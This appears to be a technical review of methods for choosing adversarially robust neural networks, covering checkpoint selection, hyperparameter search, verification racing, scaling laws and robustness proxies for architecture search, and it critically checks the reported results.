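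A training run produces a series of checkpoints, or saved copies of the network's weights. In ordinary training the last checkpoint is usually about as good as any, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that this is not true of adversarial training. Robust accuracy on test images rises sharply after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines, while the loss on attacked training images keeps falling. They call this robust overfitting. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it also occurs when training uses a multi-step attack.

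The table gives robust accuracy under PGD at the best checkpoint and averaged over the last five passes through the data. The L∞ budget is 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets. For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues further trained networks that others had published.

| Dataset | L∞, best (%) | L∞, last (%) | L2, best (%) | L2, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0 | 54.4 | 74.8 | 73.6 |
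| CIFAR-10 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 71.6 | 68.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 43.2 | 37.5 |
| ImageNet | 37.3 | 14.5 | 37.0 | 5.2 |

The choice of checkpoint can affect robust accuracy more than the choice of training method. The reported robust accuracy of TRADES on CIFAR-10 was 56.6%, which researchers took as a clear improvement over PGD adversarial training. Much of this apparent advantage came from stopping early. When Rice and colleagues ran the TRADES code to the end, robust accuracy fell from 55.9% at the best checkpoint to 49.4%. Plain PGD adversarial training, stopped at its best checkpoint, reached 57.7% with the same architecture and the same 20-step attack.

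These best checkpoints were chosen on the test set, which a developer should not do. Rice and colleagues therefore held back 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images, attacked them during training and kept the checkpoint that did best on them. For a ResNet18, this checkpoint had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint of the run, a selection regret of 0.2 points.

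Measuring a checkpoint's robustness with an attack takes little compute. A ten-step attack on 1,000 images needs about 10,000 forward and backward passes, while one epoch of adversarial training on the other 49,000 images needs about 540,000. Checking a checkpoint after every epoch therefore adds about 2% to the training run. A robustness predictor could save at most that 2%, and it would have to be refitted as the weights changed.

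PGD was used both to train these networks and to choose the checkpoint, so the result needs confirmation from another attack. According to Rice and colleagues' code page, Croce and Hein tested the early-stopped CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack in April 2020, and the networks ranked fifth overall and first among defences that used no extra data. They were therefore robust by the standards of the time, but the ranking doesn't show how much early stopping improved their accuracy under AutoAttack.

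Weight penalties and two kinds of data augmentation, also meant to reduce overfitting, each left the ResNet18 with lower robust accuracy at the end of training than early stopping did. Only additional images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, clearly helped. The choice of checkpoint still mattered with this extra data, because robust accuracy varied widely from one checkpoint to the next. It reached 59.8% at the best checkpoint but averaged only 52.9% at the end of training.

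More recent training methods use far more data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained their most robust network on 300 million different synthetic images and kept a running average of the weights, which smooths out fluctuations between checkpoints. In most of their smaller experiments, the network trained on each image only once and so had little opportunity to memorise it. But Pan, Wu and colleagues, in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, still describe robust overfitting as a significant challenge in adversarial training.

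### Tuning hyperparameters with cheaper training

Hyperparameters are settings the developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate or batch size. Comparing them takes much longer than comparing checkpoints because each setting needs its own training run. In *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023) proposed using adversarial training with a weak attack to predict which settings will work best with a strong one.

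One study examined training in two phases, ordinary and then adversarial. Three hyperparameters (learning rate, momentum and batch size) can take different values in each phase. Three more are the attack's step size, the share of training given to the adversarial phase and the share of adversarial examples in each batch. Letting the phases use different values reduced the lowest achievable error on adversarial examples by a relative 5% on average. It also increased the number of possible settings from 320 to 2,560, so searching them requires trials that take little compute.

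Mendes and colleagues extended taKG, a multi-fidelity optimiser, which is a search method that mixes full trials with trials that take less compute.

1. Train networks with a few settings, some of them only briefly.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the error from the hyperparameters and from how thorough the training was.
3. Use the model to pick the next trial, weighing what it would reveal about full training against the time it would take.
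4. Add the result and repeat until time runs out, then recommend the setting expected to do best under full training.

Earlier work measured how thorough a trial was by the number of passes through the data. Mendes and colleagues added the number of attack steps, so a trial could use 1, 5, 10 or 20 steps of PGD. On ImageNet, training with one step typically took 54% less time than training with 20, and training with five steps took 42% less.

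On ImageNet, the errors after low-compute and full adversarial training had a correlation above 0.95, even with one attack step. With five or ten steps, the correlation was above 0.8 for all datasets and usually above 0.9. The lowest correlation was 0.53, for single-step training on SVHN at a budget of 8/255, probably because catastrophic overfitting ruins only some single-step runs.

To compare search methods, they first trained networks with all 19,208 combinations of hyperparameters, budgets and levels of thoroughness, which took about 50,000 GPU hours. Each search could then look up its results instead of training networks. The last three columns show how much faster the new method found a setting as good as each rival's final one.

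| Dataset and budget | Correlation, 1 step against 20 | Speedup over taKG with passes only | Speedup over HyperBand | Speedup over Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2/255 | above 0.95 | 1.28 | 1.97 | 2.45 |
| SVHN, 8/255 | as low as 0.53 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 5.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 12/255 | above 0.90 | about 1.45 | – | – |

HyperBand starts many short runs and repeatedly gives more time to the better ones. The Bayesian optimisation in the last column uses only full training runs. The CIFAR-10 figure follows from the reported search times of 22 and 32 hours.

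The largest speedup came on the dataset with the weakest correlation. One explanation is that the optimiser can learn how informative one-step training is, use five or ten steps where they are more informative, and check promising settings with full training, rather than simply choosing the winner of the low-compute trials. Under the gain formula given earlier, a correlation of 0.53 would severely limit the gain from a one-off selection, but it does less harm when later measurements can correct the errors. Varying only the number of attack steps worked worse than varying only the number of passes, so attacks with fewer steps were useful as an addition to shorter training.

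The experiment shows that low-compute adversarial training can shorten a search, but not that the search finds more robust networks. The search minimised the average of the error on unchanged images and the error on adversarial examples, and Mendes and colleagues report only this average for the settings it found. A network with 10% error on unchanged images and 50% on adversarial examples has the same average as one with 20% and 40%, although the second is 10 points more robust. Mendes and colleagues also did not test the chosen settings with AutoAttack.

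### Racing finished networks against each other

Once the networks are trained, the developer only has to measure their robustness. This can still take weeks if the developer wants to prove robustness rather than test it with attacks, since verifying one image can take hours. *Accelerating Adversarially Robust Model Selection for Deep Neural Networks via Racing* (König, Hoos and van Rijn, 2024) reduced the work by dropping weak candidates during the measurement. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) describes the procedure in detail.

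1. Run all test images through every network and record each logit margin, the gap between the two highest logits.
2. For each network separately, sort the images from the smallest logit margin to the largest, so that those most likely to be vulnerable come first.
3. Try to prove that each network is robust on the first image in its own list.
4. Count the proofs obtained so far and drop every network that has fewer than the leader.
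5. Continue down the lists with the networks that remain. If several are left at the end, pick one of them at random.

Dropping a network after a single failure gives the right answer if the sorting is perfect, because the first network to obtain a proof is then always the one with the fewest vulnerable images. Suppose network A is vulnerable on 30 of 100 images and network B on 40. Both fail on their first 30 images and stay tied at zero proofs. A then succeeds on its 31st image while B fails again, so B drops out.

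If the sorting is imperfect, the race can eliminate the wrong network at the start. If one of B's robust images comes first in its list, B has one proof to A's zero, and A is eliminated. A network whose vulnerable images have large logit margins is a particular risk, because it can eliminate better candidates before its own failures appear. Ngnawé and colleagues found two such networks among 19. They also found that logit scales differ between networks, but this doesn't affect the race, which compares logit margins only within one network.

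A more cautious version, called F-Race, drops a network only when there is statistical evidence against it. After each image, it uses Cochran's Q test to check whether the networks' yes-or-no success rates differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, a follow-up test identifies the networks that are significantly worse at the 5% level. This makes F-Race less likely to drop a good network because of unlucky early results, but slower to drop weak ones.

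König tested the methods on 31 MNIST networks at an L∞ budget of 0.04 and 27 CIFAR-10 networks at 0.008, using the first 100 test images of each dataset. Each proof attempt had a one-hour limit.

| Networks | Verifying everything (hours) | Race with sorting (hours) | Speedup | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 for MNIST | 1,380.93 | 12.83 | 108 | 0 |
| 27 for CIFAR-10 | 558.44 | 13.18 | 42 | 0 |

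The race with sorting found the best network on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The MNIST result means little, because some of those networks were robust on all 100 images and every method found one of them. The CIFAR-10 result is more informative, because there, immediate dropping without sorting chose a worse network in all 200 random orders that König tried. A network with 60% robust accuracy has a 40% chance of failing on the first random image, and one failure eliminates it if any other network succeeds. F-Race dropped networks more cautiously than the unsorted race but needed many more proofs than the sorted one.

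Attempting fewer proofs explains only part of the speedup. Even if the CIFAR-10 race had dropped 26 of its 27 networks after the first image, it would have made 126 attempts (27 on that image and 99 on the remaining network) instead of 2,700, which is 21 times fewer. The measured speedup is a factor of 42, so the average attempt in the race must also have taken less than half as long, evidently because the race eliminated networks that were slow to verify.

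This is partly because a verification attempt that runs out of time or memory scores zero in the race, the same as a vulnerable image, so the method favours networks that are easy to verify. That is reasonable if the developer needs a certificate, but the winner may not have the highest true robust accuracy.

"Best" also means best on only 100 images. With that sample size, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so the winner could easily lose to a close rival on the full test set. Choosing was also easier than the number of candidates suggests, because 12 of the MNIST networks and 15 of the CIFAR-10 networks were not robust on any image. The two successes are encouraging, but a convincing test would need many sets of candidates that are close in robustness.

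### When the order depends on the budget

The race ranks networks at one perturbation budget, and another budget might give a different order. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues propose comparing networks over the whole range of budgets. For each image they estimate the critical ε, the largest budget at which a verifier can prove that the predicted class stays correct. The critical ε is a proven counterpart to the input margin. The critical values over many images form the network's robustness distribution.

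The values followed a log-normal distribution for 11 of 12 ordinary MNIST networks, which means that their logarithms were normally distributed. If the logarithms have mean μ and standard deviation s, the share of correctly classified images that stay robust at budget ε is

1 − Φ((ln ε − μ)/s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose network A has a median critical ε of 0.04 and an s of 0.3, while B has a median of 0.035 and an s of 0.8. At a budget of 0.03, A is robust on 83% of these images and B on 58%. At 0.06, the figures are 9% for A and 25% for B. Someone who expects small perturbations should choose A, and someone who expects large ones should choose B.

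Bosman and colleagues find the critical ε by a form of binary search, trying several budgets in parallel and cancelling attempts that another result makes unnecessary. Locating one value on a grid of 16 budgets takes about four proofs in an ordinary binary search, while robust accuracy at a fixed budget takes one, so the extra work is worthwhile only if the budget is uncertain. Complete verification also took too long for some larger networks, and the distributions for the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs, were not dependable as a result. For most of the adversarially trained networks, the critical ε values did not follow a log-normal distribution, so a developer cannot assume that formula for these networks, which are the most likely candidates.

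### Forecasting robustness from the size of the network and its data

Nobody can race networks that are too expensive to train more than once. For these, a developer can fit a curve to smaller training runs and extrapolate. Such curves are called scaling laws, and Bartoldson and colleagues developed them for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. For synthetic images of a given quality, one of their laws has the form

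loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights in the network and D the number of training images. The first term falls as the network grows, the second falls as the data grows, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Two further parameters let B and E depend on image quality, as measured by a standard score called FID, which is lower for more realistic images.

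To fit the law's parameters, they trained eight Wide ResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on synthetic datasets of 5 million to 100 million images. The law then accurately predicted the losses for two image generators that they had not used for fitting.

The law also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between network size N and number of training images D. Training takes about 7,822·N·D arithmetic operations, so for a fixed number of operations C, a larger network must be trained on fewer images. The predicted loss is lowest when α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β, the point at which the benefit of a slightly larger network equals the harm from using fewer images. The best network size is then proportional to C^(β/(α+β)). The fitted exponent is 0.48, so with ten times the compute, the best network is about three times larger and is trained on about 3.3 times as many images.

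Bartoldson and colleagues used this forecast to choose what to train. By this forecast, the previous record holder, a Wide ResNet with 267 million weights and 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, was too large for the compute spent on it. With the same compute, they trained a network of 79 million weights on more data and reached 71.59%. Networks larger than the predicted optimum did worse at this budget, as forecast. With more compute, another network chosen in the same way reached 73.71%.

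This is good evidence that an estimate can guide a choice, because AutoAttack, which was not used to fit the law, confirmed the result. However, the experiments cover only one dataset, one family of architectures and one training method. The law also gives the same forecast for any two networks with the same number of weights and the same data, so it cannot choose between architectures of equal size. All the experiments together took more than 10²² operations, several times as many as the record network, so fitting such a law makes most sense when others can reuse it.

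The law also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited compute and perfect training images. To find out why, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked images that the record network had misclassified. Assuming they would have classified all the others correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%. They judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the original class. Robust accuracy at 8/255 is therefore an imperfect target, because a network marked wrong on these images may be describing them correctly.

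### Forecasting text classifiers from their training data

Dang, Le and Le (2024), in *A Curious Case of Searching for the Correlation between Training Data*, predicted robustness from the training data alone. They studied text classifiers made by fine-tuning a pretrained language model such as BERT or RoBERTa, which means training it briefly on labelled texts. Attacks on these classifiers replace words with near-synonyms or misspell them.

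They drew many small training sets from nine public collections, including news articles, product reviews and banking queries. For each set they computed 13 features, such as the number of classes, the number of distinct words, how far apart the classes are when texts are mapped by meaning, and the error rate of a small network trained on the same texts. They then fine-tuned a classifier on each set, attacked it in four ways and recorded the attacks' average success rate. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict this rate from the features.

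The forest's mean absolute error was 3.7 percentage points for BERT and 2.5 for RoBERTa on training sets from collections represented in its own training data. On training sets from other collections, the error was about 4.5 points for both. In one example, a forecast took 153 seconds, compared with 4,808 seconds for fine-tuning and attacking the classifier. The speedup ranged from 30 to 193 times.

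The accuracy on unseen collections may be somewhat too high. The nine collections include two versions of the Amazon reviews and two of the Yelp reviews, so a collection held back for testing can closely resemble one in the training data.

Dang and colleagues did not report using the forecasts to choose a model, and they leave selecting or pruning training data to future work. The features describe only the data, so two BERT classifiers trained on the same texts with different learning rates would get the same forecast. The method could help choose between training sets, but some of its most informative features are of little use even there. For example, the task usually fixes the number of classes, so a bank that has to distinguish 77 kinds of query cannot reduce them to two to make its classifier more robust.

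### Using a faster attack instead

Researchers first tried to predict robustness because attacks were slow, so a faster attack weakens the case for prediction. Pan and colleagues report that AutoAttack needed 114.6 and 177.0 GPU hours for the two leading CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench. Their alternative, the Constraint Relaxation Attack, temporarily allows changes larger than the budget, so the search can leave places where every small step within the budget makes the attack worse. At each step, the attack also cuts the change back to the budget and checks whether the result fools the network. The step size halves every 30 steps to make the search finer.

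The new attack gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 published networks, and used on average 38.3 times fewer forward passes and 15.9 times fewer backward passes. For the most robust CIFAR-10 network, it lowered the measured robust accuracy from 73.71% to 73.59% and used 173 passes per image, compared with 7,241 for AutoAttack. If running time falls in proportion, evaluating this network would take about three hours instead of 114.6.

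The better attack also reversed the order of two networks. Their robust accuracy was 68.06% and 67.73% under AutoAttack, but 67.35% and 67.55% under the better attack. Choosing by AutoAttack would have meant a regret of about 0.2 points, which matters little outside leaderboards.

An attack this fast usually removes the need to predict the robustness of finished networks. Suppose a developer trains a network with ten-step PGD for 200 epochs on 50,000 images. This takes about 220 million passes, counting forward and backward passes separately. Running AutoAttack on 10,000 test images would add at most 72 million, about a third of the training total, while the new attack would add 1.7 million, less than 1%. Training a separate predictor for each candidate would not save computation, because its labels require thousands of attacks.

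The attack is not enough in two cases. The first is when a candidate has gradient masking, which could make it look more robust than it is because the attack relies entirely on gradients. It would be sensible to run Square Attack, which is part of AutoAttack and does not use gradients, on the leading candidates. The second is when a developer needs certified robustness, where racing is still useful because an attack cannot provide a proof.

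A faster attack does not reduce training time. Using the figures above, training 1,000 untrained architectures would take 220 billion passes, and attacking the finished networks would take 1.7 billion.

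## Choosing an architecture before training it

Predicting robustness could save the most computation when the candidate networks are still untrained. A network's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and the connections between them. In neural architecture search, the developer defines a set of permitted architectures, called the search space, and an algorithm looks for a good one. Measuring a candidate's robustness properly would require adversarially training the network and then attacking it, so researchers have tried to judge architectures with little or no separate training of each one.

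Many studies use a search space called DARTS, which describes a small block called a cell. The final network stacks about 20 cells. Each cell has four internal nodes with two inputs each. Every input goes through one operation, such as a convolution, a pooling step or a skip connection (which leaves the input unchanged).

### Sharing one set of weights

*When NAS Meets Robustness* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2019) trained one large network, called a supernet, that contains every candidate as a part. Each cell has 14 connections, which can each carry a convolution, an unchanged copy of the input, both or neither. This allows about 270 million different cells. The method has four steps.

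1. For each batch of training images, pick a random subnetwork.
2. Attack it with seven-step PGD and update its weights, which it shares with every other subnetwork that uses the same connections.
3. After training, sample 1,000 subnetworks and continue adversarial training on each for three epochs.
4. Measure their accuracy under PGD on validation images.

This works only if the subnetworks would rank in the same order when trained separately. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work on shared weights to support this assumption, but did not test it under adversarial training.

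The 1,000 subnetworks averaged 50.3% robust accuracy. Most were close to that, but some were far lower. A linear classifier given only each subnetwork's list of connections separated the 300 most robust from the 300 least robust with 98.7% accuracy, though this was measured on the same 600 subnetworks it was fitted to. Almost all its weights were positive, so subnetworks with more connections tended to be more robust. Size probably explains part of this effect, because every extra convolution adds parameters. When Guo and colleagues grouped subnetworks by their number of convolutions, small and medium ones were more robust if more of the convolutions lay between consecutive nodes.

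They also allowed every cell in the network to be different, which makes the search space far larger. To narrow it down, they computed a matrix for each cell that records how strongly its input and output channels are active at the same positions, and measured how much an attack changes this matrix. Across 50 subnetworks, a smaller change in the deeper cells went with a smaller gap between clean accuracy (accuracy on unchanged images) and robust accuracy, so they rejected candidates with large changes. However, a less robust network can have a smaller gap, as with the gap between training and test data.

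The network from this larger space, RobNet-free, kept 52.57% accuracy under 100-step PGD, compared with 47.46% for DenseNet-121, the best of four hand-designed networks. RobNet-large, which uses one repeated cell, reached 49.44% under 20-step PGD after full training, slightly below the 50.3% average of the random subnetworks. RobNet-large may therefore be no better than a random choice from its own search space, though the two figures come from different images and possibly different attack settings.

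### Optimising a score during the search

Differentiable search treats the choice of operations as continuous. Every connection carries all the permitted operations at once, each multiplied by a variable α. Gradient descent adjusts these variables, and the final architecture keeps the operations with the largest ones. Hosseini, Yang and Xie (2020), in *DSRNA*, added a robustness score R to the objective:

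minimise over α: L(w*(α), α) − γ·R(w*(α), α),

where L is the loss on validation images, w*(α) the weights that minimise the training loss for that α, and γ a constant set to 0.01.

They tried two scores. For the certified bound, they enclose the output of each block between two linear functions and combine these enclosures into a bound for the whole network. The Jacobian bound requires less computation:

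R = −(δ/N) · Σᵢ (1/K) · Σₖ ||Jₖ(xᵢ)||,

where δ is the budget, N the number of images, K the number of outputs and Jₖ(xᵢ) the gradient of output k with respect to image i. For an L∞ budget, the norm is the sum of absolute entries. The linear classifier with weights (3, 4) has a norm of 7, so a budget of 0.1 can change its output by at most 0.7 and R is −0.7. For a real network the formula is approximate, because it uses only the slope at the image itself.

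The Jacobian bound depends on the scale of the logits. Dividing every logit by ten would improve R from −0.7 to −0.07 without moving the decision boundary. The loss term discourages very small logits, but shrinking the logits can still improve the score without making the network more robust.

Hosseini and colleagues report that the certified-bound version has 60.22% accuracy under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 and 97.42% on unchanged images. This combination is hard to believe because their main text describes 600 epochs of training without mentioning adversarial examples, and ordinary training normally leaves networks fragile. In *On Adversarial Robustness*, Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) used the same budget to attack PC-DARTS, an ordinarily trained network from the same search space. Its accuracy was 9.84% under ten-step PGD. A different cell is unlikely to explain a 50-point difference,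 and gradient masking is one possible explanation. Hosseini and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, which might have exposed it.

The average certified margin on CIFAR-10 was 0.0049 in L∞ for the certified-bound version and 0.0024 for RobNet-large. The certified-bound version came from a search that maximised this kind of bound, but the Jacobian version, whose search did not, reached 0.0048, so the two search scores seem to favour similar properties. All three margins are less than a sixth of the 8/255 budget used in the attacks.

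### Learning to predict the scores

A surrogate is a model trained to predict a candidate network's robustness score from a description of its architecture, so it can compare candidates before they are trained. *Bi-fidelity Evolutionary Multiobjective Search for Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Architectures* (Liu, Cheng and Jin, 2022) combines a surrogate with a supernet.

They first measured 200 subnetworks on all 10,000 validation images and trained the surrogate to predict the average of clean and adversarial error. An evolutionary algorithm then generated new architectures and scored each by its clean error and its adversarial error on a fifth of the images, and by the surrogate's prediction. Every 20 generations, they measured ten more architectures on all the images and retrained the surrogate. To save time, they used single-step FGSM instead of PGD in these evaluations. The surrogate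 therefore learned to predict how a subnetwork with inherited weights performs against a weak attack, which is quite different from the robust accuracy of a fully trained network.

For the final comparison, Liu and colleagues did use full adversarial training. They trained four architectures found without the surrogate and 16 found with it, eight for each of two types of surrogate. The table gives averages calculated from their individual results.

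| Search | Networks trained | Mean clean accuracy (%) | Mean accuracy under 100-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without surrogate | 4 | 84.95 | 52.03 |
| With neural-network surrogate | 8 | 85.46 | 52.11 |
| With radial-basis surrogate | 8 | 85.56 | 52.15 |

The surrogate added about 0.1 points of robust accuracy and half a point of clean accuracy. All 20 networks had between 51.6% and 52.7% robust accuracy, so choosing among them with a better estimate could add little more.

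On SVHN, the best of these networks kept 85.7% accuracy under seven-step PGD, 73.7% under 20 steps and 66.3% under 100. A drop this large suggests that the attack had not found the worst changes, and more steps or a different attack might lower accuracy further. The six rival networks lost only 8 to 10 points between seven and 100 steps, about half as much, so the best network may have been harder to attack by this method rather than more robust.

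Sun, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Search of Comprehensively Robust Neural Architectures via Multi-fidelity Evaluation*, searched for architectures that resist many kinds of change. They evaluated networks on clean accuracy and 11 attacks, including hue shifts, rotations and PGD with small budgets. To reduce the number of evaluations, they sampled five subnetworks and merged measures whose results correlated at about 0.7 or more. Five is very few, because two unrelated, normally distributed measures would reach a Pearson correlation of 0.7 on five networks about one time in ten.

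They trained a surrogate on 200 architectures, each measured on only 100 images, and refined it with measurements on 5,000 images for the most promising ones. The search took 0.5 GPU days, compared with 1.5 without the surrogate and 2.5 without either shortcut. The chosen architectures had average accuracies of 71.75%, 71.38% and 71.51%, respectively, over the 12 measures. The two shortcuts together cut the search time by 80%, apparently without lowering accuracy, though each figure seems to come from one search.

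Sun and colleagues also included a randomly chosen architecture, which few other studies do. It averaged about 58% over the same measures (the paper prints 51.08%, which doesn't match the row it summarises). The network chosen by the search clearly did better, but one random draw can't represent the search space. This one was unusually poor even on unchanged images, with 87.99% accuracy against 92.31% for the chosen network. All the networks compared had ordinary training, and the L∞ attacks used a budget of only 1/255.

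### Scoring untrained networks

A zero-cost proxy needs neither a supernet nor labels. It gives a candidate random starting weights, passes a few images through it and computes a score. Researchers first designed such proxies to forecast clean accuracy. According to Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, Lukasik and colleagues showed in 2023 that some of them can also forecast robustness, and Ha and colleagues then designed a proxy called CRoZe specifically for robustness. Both approaches still require adversarial examples, so Feng and colleagues proposed one that doesn't. Their score is

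R = −exp(t·k) × || (l(x + h·z) − l(x)) / h ||,

and a higher value should mean a more robust architecture.

The number k is the average entry in a table called the neural tangent kernel. To build the table, Feng and colleagues calculate the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights for each image, then take the dot product of each pair of gradients. The dot product is large when a change of weights that alters the output for one image also alters it for the other. They use 25 images and 50 sampled weights in each of 11 layers.

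The other factor measures how sharply the loss curves around the image. Let l(x) be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and let z be a direction of length 1 given by the signs of that gradient. The factor is the length of the change in the gradient when the image moves a distance h along z, divided by h. For example, if the gradient is (2, 1) at the image and (5, 5) after a move of length 10, it has changed by (3, 4), which has length 5, so the factor is 5/10 = 0.5. A network whose loss curves sharply gets a large factor and therefore a low score.

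The constant t represents training time in the theory, but Feng and colleagues set it to five million and say that in practice it balances the two factors.

### Testing the derivation

Feng and colleagues present the proxy as theoretically justified. They derive it as follows.

1. Start from a known result for extremely wide networks, which limits the squared error after training to exp(−λt) times the error at the start. Here λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel and describes how fast the network learns what it learns most slowly.
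2. Apply this result to adversarial examples in place of ordinary images.
3. Replace the starting error on adversarial examples with the curvature of the loss around the ordinary image.
4. Replace −λ for adversarial examples with +λ for ordinary images.
5. Compute λ as the average entry of the kernel, and put a minus sign in front of the whole expression.

The known result describes training on a fixed set of images. Adversarial training changes the images at every update, so the result does not automatically apply to it. The result also limits only the error on training images, so robust overfitting could still occur.

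The theorem behind the use of curvature requires the loss gradient to point in the direction of greatest curvature. Feng and colleagues conclude that this condition holds approximately in practice. They cite earlier measurements on CIFAR-10, in which the alignment between the two directions was 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 afterwards (1 is a perfect match). But they compute the proxy on networks with random weights, and neither measurement is of such a network. The network before fine-tuning is the closer of the two to an untrained one, and its alignment is far from 1.

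The distance h is also much too large to measure curvature near the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so moving it by h = 50 along z changes each value by 50/√3072, or about 0.9. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is 29 times a budget of 8/255. Standardising the input first would reduce the ratio, but the move would still be several times the budget. When Feng and colleagues varied h from 0.5 to 5,000, Kendall's tau between the proxy and robust accuracy stayed at 0.33. The local curvature the theory describes therefore seems to have little influence on the ranking.

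Replacing −λ with +λ is the weakest step. In the original bound, a larger eigenvalue for adversarial examples means a lower adversarial loss. In the proxy, a larger eigenvalue for ordinary images means a less robust network. Feng and colleagues made the swap because they had observed that the kernel measure correlates positively with clean accuracy and negatively with robust accuracy. An appendix tries to justify it with the equation

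λ(adversarial) = −λ(ordinary) + B + ξ,

where B depends on the losses before and after training and ξ is whatever amount makes the two sides equal. This doesn't show that the eigenvalues move in opposite directions. Suppose B is 1 for two networks. If both eigenvalues are 1 in the first network and 2 in the second, the equation holds with ξ equal to 1 and 3, yet the eigenvalues rise together. One would expect them to do so at small budgets, because an adversarial example is nearly the same image as the original.

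Nor is the average entry of a kernel its smallest eigenvalue. For two images, one network might have the kernel

[2 1; 1 2], with eigenvalues 1 and 3 and an average entry of 1.5,

and another the kernel

[5 4; 4 5], with eigenvalues 1 and 9 and an average entry of 4.5.

The smallest eigenvalue is the same in both, while k is three times larger in the second. The proxy may still be useful, but like any empirical formula, it has to be justified by how well it predicts robustness.

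### What the search found

Feng and colleagues drew 1,000 random architectures from the DARTS space, picked the one with the highest score and trained it adversarially. The table compares it with other architectures on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Feng and colleagues took the CRoZe result from the paper that introduced CRoZe.

| Architecture | How it was chosen | 20-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Search time (GPU days) |
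|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | By hand | 45.86 | 43.22 | – |
| DenseNet-121 | By hand | 50.49 | 47.46 | – |
| DARTS | Search for clean accuracy | 50.45 | 46.79 | 1.0 |
| PDARTS | Search for clean accuracy | 51.32 | 48.52 | 0.3 |
| RobNet-free | Shared weights | 52.09 | 48.56 | over 3.3 (estimate) |
| DSRNA | Differentiable robustness score | 49.11 | 44.87 | 0.4 |
| RACL | Differentiable score based on the Lipschitz constant | 52.18 | 48.59 | 0.5 |
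| CRoZe | Zero-cost proxy | – | 48.14 | 0.2 |
| Feng and colleagues | Zero-cost proxy | 52.75 | 49.97 | 0.017 |

The older searches for robust architectures gained almost nothing here. RobNet-free and RACL beat PDARTS, whose search ignored robustness, by 4 and 7 images in 10,000. DSRNA did worse than both networks chosen for clean accuracy, and its 49.11% under PGD is 11 points below the 60% reported in its paper. Evidently, an architecture can score well on the measure a search optimises without having an advantage after adversarial training.

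The architecture selected with the new proxy is 1.4 points more accurate than RACL under AutoAttack. It also had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, with 29.95% against 25.58% for the runner-up, and on ImageNet, with 10.38% against 9.42%. These are the best results for any zero-cost proxy in the comparison, and the search did not use AutoAttack.

However, the CIFAR-10 result comes from a single run. In an appendix, Feng and colleagues repeated the search and training twice and got an average of 51.98% under 20-step PGD (standard deviation 0.02), below RACL's 52.18% and RobNet-free's 52.09%. They explain that researchers in this field conventionally report their best architecture. A separate comparison in the paper lists a network with 52.00%, which matches one of the two repeats, so the 52.75% in the main table appears to be the best of three runs. They don't report AutoAttack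 results for the repeats.

Feng and colleagues also did not train a random sample of the 1,000 architectures for comparison. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the result comes from the proxy and how much from the search space and the training procedure. The closest available comparison is with networks selected using NASWOT, a zero-cost proxy for clean accuracy. Their robust accuracy averaged 51.53%, with a standard deviation of 0.89, and the new proxy's average is only 0.45 percentage points higher.

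The large advantage over ResNet-18 also needs caution. Rice and colleagues obtained 53.1% accuracy under PGD with a ResNet-18 by stopping adversarial training at the right checkpoint, about the same as the searched architecture. The attack settings differ, and ResNet-18 has more than three times as many weights, but the 45.86% in the table clearly understates the accuracy ResNet-18 can reach.

Results on other datasets give a further reason for doubt. Feng and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 architecture on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. It had the highest accuracy of all the networks under single-step FGSM, 32.81%, but only 15.72% under 20-step PGD, compared with 22.74% for PDARTS and 24.32% for DSRNA. On SVHN, the chosen architecture kept 91.64% accuracy under PGD, while the best checkpoint in the study by Rice and colleagues had 61.0%. A gap of 30 points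 suggests a weaker attack or masked gradients, but there is no AutoAttack result to test this.

The search takes about 24 minutes for 1,000 architectures, or 1.5 seconds each. Feng and colleagues took 8.5 GPU days, about 500 times as long, to train a supernet and search it, and the resulting network had 50.79% accuracy under PGD. RACL's search takes about 12 hours longer than this one. The chosen architecture still needs full adversarial training whichever method is used, so the time saved matters less to a developer than the ratio of search times suggests.

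### How well the proxy ranks architectures

To measure the proxy's accuracy, Feng and colleagues adversarially trained 223 architectures from the DARTS space and published the results as the Tiny-RobustBench dataset. Kendall's tau between the proxy and robust accuracy was 0.33, compared with between −0.14 and 0.23 for six older proxies. Under the normal model used earlier, a ranking with a tau of 0.33 would give about half the gain of a perfect ranking.

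Most of this correlation may come from the kernel alone. An earlier proxy, MGM, is the average kernel entry, k, and a higher value is meant to indicate better clean accuracy. Its tau with robust accuracy on Tiny-RobustBench was −0.29. Reversing its sign gives 0.29, so the curvature factor adds only 0.04 to reach 0.33. Feng and colleagues also use this negative correlation as part of their evidence for changing the sign in their derivation, so 0.33 does not independently confirm the theory.

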